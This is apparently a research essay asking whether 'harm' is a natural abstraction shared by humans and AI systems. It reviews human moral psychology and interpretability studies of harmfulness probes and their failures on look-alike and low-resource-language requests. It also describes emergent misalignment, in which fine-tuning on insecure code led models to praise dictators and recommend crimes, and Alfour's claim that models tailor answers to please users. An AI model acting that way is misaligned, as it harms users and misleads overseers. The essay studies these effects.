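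Fort and colleagues made image classifiers much harder to fool by giving them several versions of each image at different resolutions and requiring the same answer for all of them. The answer could still be changed, but the necessary changes now made sense to people. For example, a cloud altered to look like a mountain to the classifier had a dark outline, with the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant altered to look like a dinosaur was green and had spikes. Kulveit concludes that learners converge on human-like visual concepts from ordinary photographs only if their design includes a constraint like this.

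The result can also support Wentworth's view. An apple remains an apple when the observer steps back from it, so the constraint gave the classifier correct information about the world. The earlier classifier may have failed because it missed part of the natural abstraction, rather than because there was none. The equivalent constraint for harm is less clear. One candidate is that a verdict should stay the same when someone describes the same event in different words, but this would not rule out a concept of harm that consistently excluded humiliation, for example.

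Small differences between concepts matter more when a system searches for the best option. Suppose an AI system considers 1,000 business plans that are all harmless by its own concept of harm, but ten are harmful by the human concept. The two concepts agree on the other 99%. If the system picks a plan at random, or picks the most profitable one when profit is unrelated to harm, there is a 1% chance that the plan is harmful. But harmful plans are often profitable because they skip precautions. If all ten are among the 20 most profitable plans, in random order, the most profitable plan has a 50% chance of being harmful.

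Kulveit raises this concern about goodness with language models such as Claude Opus 3 in mind. Some people believe that Opus 3 has learned a general and possibly natural concept of good. If it has, people would have less to fear from handing important decisions to such systems, but Kulveit doesn't claim to know whether it has.

Commenters on the essay disagree about how much the distinction matters. One argues that nearly all learners face pressure to predict accurately and use resources efficiently, and that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if convergence required anything more. This commenter guesses that "good", as humans understand it, is not a natural abstraction in general, but thinks it may be one for a mind trying to predict humans. Harm, too, might be a natural abstraction for such a mind but not in general.

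Another commenter asks whether groups of similar things exist independently of the observer. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Someone replies with the example of dots from two sources on a sheet that has been stretched and bent until no clusters are visible. Each dot still contains the same information about which source it came from. This shows that information theory doesn't need a particular measure of similarity, but the observers do need access to the same dots. An observer of harm who had no information about what people feel or want would be missing some of the data, and no mathematical transformation could replace it.

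### An observer indifferent to people

Suppose an AI system plans the work of a large mine, and its only goal is to produce as much ore as possible. It would need to predict absences, strikes and fines. Absences depend on which events leave miners unable to work, strikes on what the miners resent, and fines on what the inspectors record. An explosion affects all three, so the system might efficiently use a single variable for whether something is bad for the miners.

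Some harms affect nothing that a system has to predict. Breathing silica dust can scar a miner's lungs without causing noticeable symptoms until after he has retired. If he doesn't know about the danger and no inspector measures the dust, the damage doesn't change anything the system has to predict. A system with limited memory would do best to ignore the damage, although it may be one of the worst harms in the mine.

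A system that also had to predict the region's hospital admissions and pension payments would need to keep information about the dust. The more of people's lives a system has to predict, the closer its concept of harm should come to the human one, as Wentworth's argument about general intelligence implies. He expects capable AI systems to keep track of the general properties of humans, though not necessarily those of particular people. An indifferent system would then probably learn that a crushed hand is bad for a miner, but it might not learn that a certain miner had hoped to play the violin.

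Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at 10–20%. Yudkowsky comments that he would not be surprised if AI systems shared human concepts used purely to predict nature, such as "electron". He expects larger differences in concepts connected with action, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI system might have no notion of effort. He thinks human values are heavily reflective.

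Harm seems to be reflective only in part. People often recognise that a burn is harmful by imagining how it would feel, which draws on their own capacity for pain. But the burn is bad because of the victim's nervous system, not the observer's. People born unable to feel pain can still learn that burns are harmful, from what others tell them and from the damage to their own skin. Another commenter similarly expects that a person could learn to predict the values of intelligent aliens without introspection. Reflection matters more when the facts about the affected party don't seem to determine whether they were harmed, as with the boy who leaves school to work on the family farm. Each observer may then rely on its own idea of a good life, and an AI system's idea could be very different from a human's.

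Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* defines natural categories using an observer with no goal except prediction. A category is natural if its boundary is simple to describe given the boundaries that this observer would draw, provided the observer favours simple explanations. Categories whose boundaries depend on values are unnatural by this standard, because values take a lot of information to specify. *Value-laden* gives the example of telling an AI system to cure cancer without any important side effects. The system can't tell which side effects are important without knowing a great deal about what people want.

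By this definition, whether harm is a natural category depends on what the system already has to predict. A system that models only rocks and weather would need a complete account of human interests to tell what counts as harm, so harm could be an unnatural category for it. Harm could be fairly natural for a system that models people well enough to predict their apologies, lawsuits and sick leave, because that system already has much of this account and would need far less additional information.

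Some boundaries might remain hard to draw even then. Yudkowsky's essay *Unnatural Categories* (2008) is about categories that people draw largely according to what matters to them, according to MinibearRex's summary in *SEQ RERUN Unnatural Categories*. The summary's example is whether Terri Schiavo was alive. She was an American woman who had been in a vegetative state for years when her family fought in court over whether doctors should remove her feeding tube. An indifferent observer could know everything about her brain and still have no reason of its own to say whether removing the tube harmed her. Predicting what each relative would say wouldn't settle the question, because the relatives disagreed.

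Soares's argument in *Niceness is unnatural* gives another reason to expect the boundary to be peculiar to humans. He points out that evolution fixed many details of human kindness, such as how far to adopt another person's aims, how long to remain patient and which kinds of cheating to notice. These details could be different in a very different mind, leaving it with something that people wouldn't recognise as kindness. Soares is discussing motives, but human instincts may likewise determine how people judge doubtful cases of harm, such as whether insulting a dead man harms him.

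Suppose the exact human concept of harm depends on 20 such details, each of which could equally well have gone either way. A species that developed its own concept independently would have about a one in a million chance of matching the human one exactly. A mind that studied people would need only 20 bits of information to learn all the details. Soares's argument is therefore strong evidence against the universal reading of the hypothesis for the exact human concept, but it makes little difference to the modelling reading. The universal reading could still be true of a rougher concept that included only the clearest harms, such as starvation and broken limbs.

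Even the rougher concept might not be universal. A commenter on Kulveit's essay suggests that "good" may be a convergent abstraction for intelligent social primates, but not for intelligent insects that live in colonies, as ants do. Such insects might have a word for damage to the colony but not care whether a worker's death was bad for the worker. They would still have to predict which workers could carry food, but a concept of damage would be enough for that.

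A mind that learns the human concept may then change it. In *Dialogue*, davidad says that the most efficient way for an AI system to acquire strategic ability involves learning practically all human concepts and "correcting" them by finding more coherent explanations. This supports the modelling reading, but a corrected concept may no longer match the human one. Suppose people think a man is harmed when his partner deceives him for thirty years, but not when he deceives himself for as long. A system might find it more coherent to count both as harm, or neither. People might accept one of these changes as an improvement, as they accepted that whales aren't fish. Or they might reject both because the system had overlooked something they care about.

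## What people and trained models show about a shared concept of harm

The minds that researchers can study have a lot in common. People have similar bodies and grow up among other people, and language models learn mostly from what people write. If two such minds agree about harm, it may be because the structure of the world led both to the concept, or only because they had similar data. In the second case, harm may be no more than a convergent abstraction.

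Agreement also does not show whether harm meets the redundancy and mediation conditions. These conditions are about how the traces of an event are related, so testing them requires examining the traces. Every language model could have a concept of harm even if most hospital notes, bank statements and memories revealed very little about who was harmed. Agreement is most informative between minds that share little except the world they live in.

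### What people agree about

One theory in moral psychology holds that people condemn acts mainly because they see harm in them. Harm here has the narrow meaning of someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. People seem to recognise this pattern even when they don't know what happened. When people are told that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, they judge that he did something immoral, although "gish" isn't a word. They also often see harm in acts that researchers designed to be harmless. Psychologists who treat loyalty, authority and purity as separate foundations of morality think that people invent these harms afterwards to justify their disapproval.

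If the theory is right, people share a template with places for an agent, an act and a victim, but fill them differently. The agent may be a corporation or a god, and the victim may be a child, a nation or a soul. The inquisitor and the liberal could share this template while disagreeing about what happens after death.

However, according to the theory, judging an act to be wrong makes people see harm in it. Two people could then agree on all the facts and still disagree about harm because only one of them disapproves of the act. The template also doesn't cover floods, which have no intentions, so evidence for it is only indirect evidence for a concept of harm that covers the farmer's losses.

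People's concepts of particular harms also change. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had widened six concepts over recent decades: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Each came to cover new kinds of case and milder cases. Psychologists extended "bullying", for example, from playgrounds to workplaces and the internet. The new kinds of case may be discoveries, since online threats can hurt people in much the same way as playground threats. Including milder cases looks more like lowering the threshold, which needn't move the centre of the concept.

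In 2016, Barrett and colleagues compared moral judgements in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders. The 322 participants judged stories in which someone stole, hit a person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either deliberately or not. Intentions affected judgements in every society, but how much they did so varied widely. Participants were judging how bad the act was, and someone who drinks poisoned water is harmed whether or not the poisoner meant it. The variation therefore suggests that cultures differ about blame, but it leaves open whether they share a concept of harm.

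Infants have had less time to learn from their culture. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, a helper that pushed it up and a hinderer that pushed it down. When offered the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. *ManyBabies 4*, a replication in 37 laboratories published in 2025, analysed the choices of 567 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Of those who saw the struggling puppet, 49% chose the helper. In a control version with a lifeless object instead of a climber, 56% chose the puppet that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

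The replication greatly weakens the case that infants under one prefer helpers. It is weaker evidence that they lack a concept of hindering, because an infant could tell the puppets apart without preferring either.

### Directions for harm inside language models

Researchers can look for the concept directly in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a text. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen so that harmful texts in a set of labelled examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

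Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes to 12 small models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The average AUROC on other requests was 0.982. Four of the models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones, and another four had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The probes worked about equally well on all of them, so the models seem to acquire this information from predicting text rather than from learning to refuse.

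Small details can change the results of such tests. In the data that Llorente-Saguer used, the harmful requests all ended with a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't. If the punctuation had not been removed, a probe could have separated them almost perfectly by detecting full stops.

The probes might detect only the model's inclination to refuse, rather than harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), researchers extracted one direction in the models' activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. They gave models a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm, telling them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests.

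Other measurements show less separation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two directions are closely aligned, with similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the maximum attainable.

Part of the explanation may be that the direction depends on the method used to extract it. Llorente-Saguer extracted two directions from the same layer, one from the activations for all the words of a request and the other from only the last position before the model's reply. They were 73° apart (90° would mean they were unrelated), yet each also worked well on the activations used to find the other. Similarly, height and vocabulary both distinguish adults from children, though neither is the same thing as being an adult. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the method rather than a unique feature of the model.

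*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the direction for harm also differs between categories of risk, while the direction for refusal is more uniform. This is some evidence that models represent several related kinds of harmfulness, which we would expect if harm were partly a list of cases.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how models trained only to predict text relate harm to other moral concepts. It fitted separate probes for six pairs of concepts, including care and harm, fairness and cheating, and loyalty and betrayal. The directions these probes found were about 75° apart on average, compared with 89° for a similar set of non-moral concepts. So the models distinguish harm from cheating and betrayal, but represent them as having something in common. They might share being bad, but the experiment doesn't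 rule out that they share only being emotionally charged. Each probe was also trained on just 32 pairs of sentences. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models separate moral concepts during their initial training in a way that resembles human judgements.

### Harmful requests and alarming ones

If harm is a natural abstraction, a model should have one concept of it across languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. They extracted a harmfulness direction from ten languages common on the internet, such as English and Japanese, and applied it to the others. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. Yet the models refused only 44% of harmful requests in the six rarest languages, compared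 with 88% in the ten common ones. Aziz and colleagues infer that the models often have the information that a request is harmful but fail to act on it.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, reply that the test was too easy. When the harmless requests are plainly about something else, a probe can succeed by detecting alarming topics or phrasing. Balani and Panda fitted probes to English requests and applied them to nine other languages. They first used harmful and harmless requests that differed in obvious ways, then ones written to resemble each other. A harmless question about how to kill a computer process, for example, looks rather like a question about how to kill a person. These are some of their AUROC figures for one model:

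| Language | Obvious differences | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model gave similar results. Poor translation can't fully explain the drop, because the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well on an automatic measure of quality, and only Telugu had a large drop. The model may understand Telugu and Amharic badly. To find out whether the problem is specific to harm, researchers could run the same test with look-alike sentences about trees. If the probe for "tree" did just as badly, the problem would lie in how the model handles those languages rather than in the concept of harm.

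Studies also find that languages partly share smaller components inside models, called features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that features related to toxic text overlap partially across languages, most of all in the middle layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that in those layers, features for harmless requests are more widely shared than features for harmful ones.

English probes also have trouble when harmful and harmless requests are about the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested five models on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one request for help with something harmful and one for help with legitimate work on the same topic. For instance, a security team analysing malicious software uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. The probes' AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these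 pairs. With their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

Schwarz then chose new thresholds to suit the matched pairs, but the probes still made errors in 23% to 33% of cases. If half of the requests are harmful, there is one bit of uncertainty about each request before the probe is applied. A verdict with a 23% error rate can leave 0.78 bits, and one with a 33% error rate can leave 0.91. When Schwarz fitted new probes to labelled pairs from three of the models, the new probes recovered the distinction. The information was in the activations, but the earlier probes could fit their original examples without using it.

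*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also finds that probes respond to apparent harmfulness. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded dangerous.

"Apparent harmfulness" is similar to recognised harm, the variable that replaced harm when some harms left no trace. Each is simpler than the intended variable but agrees with it on most examples. If 95% of a test set is easy cases, a probe that gets all of them right and guesses on the rest will be 97.5% accurate.

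These probes also test something narrower than harm. They classify requests by whether answering them would help someone do harm. Schwarz points out that this depends on the text, the requester's intention and the context, including whether the requester has permission. Of these, only the context matters to whether a flood harmed a farmer. A model could recognise requests it should refuse very well and still judge poorly whether leaving school harms a fourteen-year-old.

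### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Training a language model to do one kind of harm sometimes affects its behaviour in unrelated situations. There would be no reason for this if harm were only a list of cases. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They gave a language model further training, or fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other things. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

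A control experiment suggests that something other than harm itself connects the code with the dictators. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code had the same flaws in both versions, but its author seemed willing to sabotage an unsuspecting user only in the original. The model may have learned what sort of character it was supposed to be, much as an observer learns what sort of man the hostile landlord is.

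Nadaf's experiments support this explanation. He had one model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave him a small set of "persona" directions. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the directions from four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped substantially. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the directions may not be specific to broad misbehaviour.

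Davidad regards emergent misalignment as evidence that models generalise about what is good as well as what is bad. If a model can infer a bad character from bad code, it presumably represents which kinds of conduct go together, which supports the view that its moral concepts are more than a list. But emergent misalignment is better evidence for a concept of "malicious person" than for a concept of harm that includes harm caused by floods and honest mistakes.

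### Whether separate models reach the same direction

Different fine-tuning runs could lead to misalignment through the same internal direction or through different ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with a similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 would mean identical. Nadaf reports 0.90 for three fine-tuned versions of his model, compared with 0.11 by chance. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were in the same places in all three fine-tuned versions of a smaller model. (An attention head is a component that moves information between parts of a text.)

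These runs all began from the same model, which already contained whatever directions it had learned from text. The training data were similar too. Nadaf's three versions were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports a test with less similar data. Researchers took a misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same starting model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The medical model became more misaligned, whereas removing a shared direction should have made it less so. Removing the medical model's own direction did reduce its misalignment. So fine-tuning the same model on different data can produce similar bad behaviour through different internal changes.

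Comparisons between model families are more relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers four families. Within a single model, removing the misalignment direction changed between 21 and 51 of 115 answers, while removing a random direction changed at most two. When researchers translated a direction from one family to another, it still reduced misalignment, but random directions did about as well, so the result doesn't show that the families share a direction.

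The evidence for transfer between image generators is better. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that safety directions from one image-generating model substantially reduced unsafe images from others, with little effect on safe images. The researchers needed only safe examples to translate the directions between models.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one harmful dataset to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They didn't find a convincing one. This suggests that broad misalignment is an easy solution for that model and dataset, though the search covered only a few ways of training.

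### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, before the work on misalignment, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs or training data, or if some process text and others images. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work, along with the success of merging parts of different networks, as evidence that AI systems largely share the same internal concepts.

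*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Similarity scores tend to be higher for models with longer lists of activations, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score. After correcting for both effects, the paper finds little evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement of concepts, but they increasingly match in which items they place closest together. It calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

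Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove signs of overall convergence, so the question is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) suggests distinguishing comparisons of which items are related from comparisons of the exact distances between them.

Harms are so varied that a shared concept of harm requires models to agree about how distant things are related, as well as about close neighbours. Two models might both place a broken leg next to a sprained ankle, and slander next to gossip, while only one of them groups the broken leg with slander. The evidence that models converge on these distant relationships is disputed.

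### Davidad and Alfour on whether models have found the good

In *Dialogue*, Davidad claims that leading models have grasped a natural abstraction of good and don't merely reflect human values. This claim is much stronger than any of these experiments could support. He held a similar view until about 2012 and lost confidence in it after the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading player, in 2016. He regained confidence mainly by talking to language models about morality, and he admits that some people will find this suspicious.

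Alfour does find it suspicious. He argues that models tend to give each person answers that suit that person's psychology and vocabulary, and that people who don't get them stop using the models. He also thinks a thousand hours of conversation with anything will change someone's associations, tastes and sense of whose opinion matters, however careful they are. If so, davidad's growing confidence would be poor evidence, because it might have grown whether or not the models had grasped anything. Davidad agrees that the conversations change people. But he thinks people with this much experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer tests can't capture what they notice.

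They also disagree about what human history shows. Alfour argues that people have tried for centuries to agree on moral questions and failed, as one would expect if there were no natural abstraction to find. Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle long before anyone defined an integral. He counts the rights to life and property, the rule of law and better treatment of animals as similar early successes. Alfour answers that these rights have so many qualifications that people clearly don't understand them. Davidad also compares goodness to the theory that would unify quantum mechanics and general relativity, which he says must exist even if people can't find it. The comparison explains why people might have failed, but it also makes his claim harder to test.

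Alfour lists several kinds of progress that would change his mind: people reliably solving coordination problems, knowing how to raise children well, settling old disputes such as those over euthanasia and prisons, and having a standard way of dividing morality into parts that experts accept. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about morality will have dissolved by 2032. Most of Alfour's tests are stricter than a shared concept of harm requires, because doctors can agree that a treatment harms a patient without knowing how society should run its prisons.

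Alfour's argument most relevant to harm is that models can learn people's understanding of good more easily than good itself. Davidad wouldn't expect the two to be the same, since he thinks most people haven't grasped the abstraction. Distinguishing between their views would require cases where a model disagrees with people and later turns out to be right. Such cases are at least possible for harm. For example, a model trained only on texts from before the discovery that asbestos causes cancer might still classify asbestos dust as harmful to the people breathing it. It would then have learned more than what people recognised as harm at the time.

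### What shared text and linear probes leave open

Language models learn from human text, which weakens almost all the evidence they provide. People write about injuries, grievances and apologies in every language, so a model that predicts their writing needs some version of the concept of harm. If models with different designs agree about harm, we can rule out one particular design as the cause, but their shared source in human text could still explain the agreement. The test sentences can also come from that source. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, a language model wrote the moral sentences and their neutral counterparts.

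Davidad doesn't think models would have learned about goodness without human writing. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, an interview with Vals, he says it is crucial that current models processed human literature before they began to pursue goals. He estimates that pointing a system towards the right values takes a great deal of information, perhaps gigabits, and that human writing supplies it. A system trained from scratch to maximise a reward could easily end up strategic and amoral, as AlphaZero did. He expects independent minds to discover some principles, such as compassion and avoiding coercion. But the evidence from language models supports only the modelling reading of the hypothesis.

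A probe can also succeed without detecting a general concept of harm. Balani and Panda used 450 requests, and one of their models represents each request with 3,584 numbers. With so many more numbers than requests, a weighted sum can almost always fit any labelling of the requests, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on new requests. But if these are of the same kinds as the old ones, the probe may still succeed by relying on a list of harmful kinds of request rather than a general concept of harm.

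In the example of falls and sales, suppose a model has a separate number for each of the four possible events, equal to 1 if that event happened and 0 otherwise. Adding the numbers for a harmful fall and a harmful sale gives a perfect probe for harm. But the same method gives a perfect probe for the useless grouping if we add the numbers for a harmful fall and a harmless sale instead, so the probe for harm doesn't show that the model has a concept of harm.

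A better test is to fit the probe only to falls and apply it to sales. If the model has four separate numbers, the probe will do no better than chance on sales. If the model uses one number for harm whatever the kind of event, the probe will work on sales without any further fitting. Researchers could do the same with real harms by fitting a probe to physical injuries and testing it on slander, fraud and neglect.

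Even a perfect probe result wouldn't establish either formal condition, because a probe only measures whether a model's activations determine harm after the model has read a whole description. The conditions concern how much each trace reveals on its own and what else the traces have in common.

### An experiment on redundancy and mediation

To remove the influence of human text, the experiment could begin with a simulated world without people or language. It would contain several species that need different temperatures, foods and kinds of water. Events such as floods, injuries, thefts of food and temperature changes would happen at random, and the same event could harm one creature and help another.

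Researchers could count an event as harmful if it shortened a creature's healthy life. In a simulation, they can rerun the world without the event while keeping all other random factors the same, so they can observe the counterfactual directly. They could also compare each creature with its state before the event to see which of the two baselines fits the traces better. This definition covers only bodily harm, so the experiment would be about the rough, central concept, not disgrace or regret.

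Each trace would record something different, such as how the creature moves afterwards, what it eats, whether it returns to the place or how its companions treat it. To measure redundancy, researchers would train a program to predict harm from one trace at a time. The program's average error on new cases, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty about harm that remains once the trace is known. If 10% of events are harmful, the entropy of harm is 0.47 bits. An error of 0.05 bits would then mean that the trace removes most of that uncertainty, and an error of 0.4 bits would mean that it removes very little.

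To test mediation, researchers would train one program to predict the creature's diet from harm alone and another to predict it from harm and the record of its movements. If the second program does no better, harm accounts for what the diet and movements have in common. A weak program might miss a connection and make harm look like a better mediator than it is, so researchers should first check that the programs can find connections they have planted.

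Harm will probably fail the mediation condition for detailed traces, because a limp and a change of diet also share information about the kind of event. It would be fairer to test whether harm explains more than alternatives such as thousands of equally common random groupings, simple bodily damage, and the kind of event. Researchers could also choose the best summary using only some kinds of event, then check whether it works for the others. If harm did no better than the random groupings, that would be strong evidence that it is only a list of cases in this world.

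The next step would be to train many networks on the traces without labelling any event as harmful. Some would predict the creatures' movements, some would hunt the creatures and some would predict only the weather. Researchers could then test how much uncertainty about harm remains given a network's internal variables. By Theorem 1, if each trace leaves at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about harm, and the network's variables leave 0.1 bits of the connection between the traces unexplained, then at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty can remain. A probe that left much more uncertainty than this would suggest that the network stores the information in a form that is hard to read.

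If the networks that hunt and the networks that predict movements both had a simple variable for harm, neither human text nor a shared goal could explain it. If the weather networks lacked one, that would be evidence against the universal reading, at least for minds with nothing to gain from modelling living things. The result would also depend on how the researchers built the world. If every creature limped when hurt, the researchers would have made harm redundant by design, so they would need to test many worlds, including some in which creatures hide their injuries from predators.

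Researchers could take the same measurements from records of people, using sources that aren't derived from one another, such as blood tests, spending and friends' accounts. They can't rerun a person's life without the event, so they would have to start with harms that rarely happen without such an event, such as fractures from a punch. They could then add cases in which people's interests differ, like the two women left infertile by the same drug, and measure how much each source still reveals about who was harmed.
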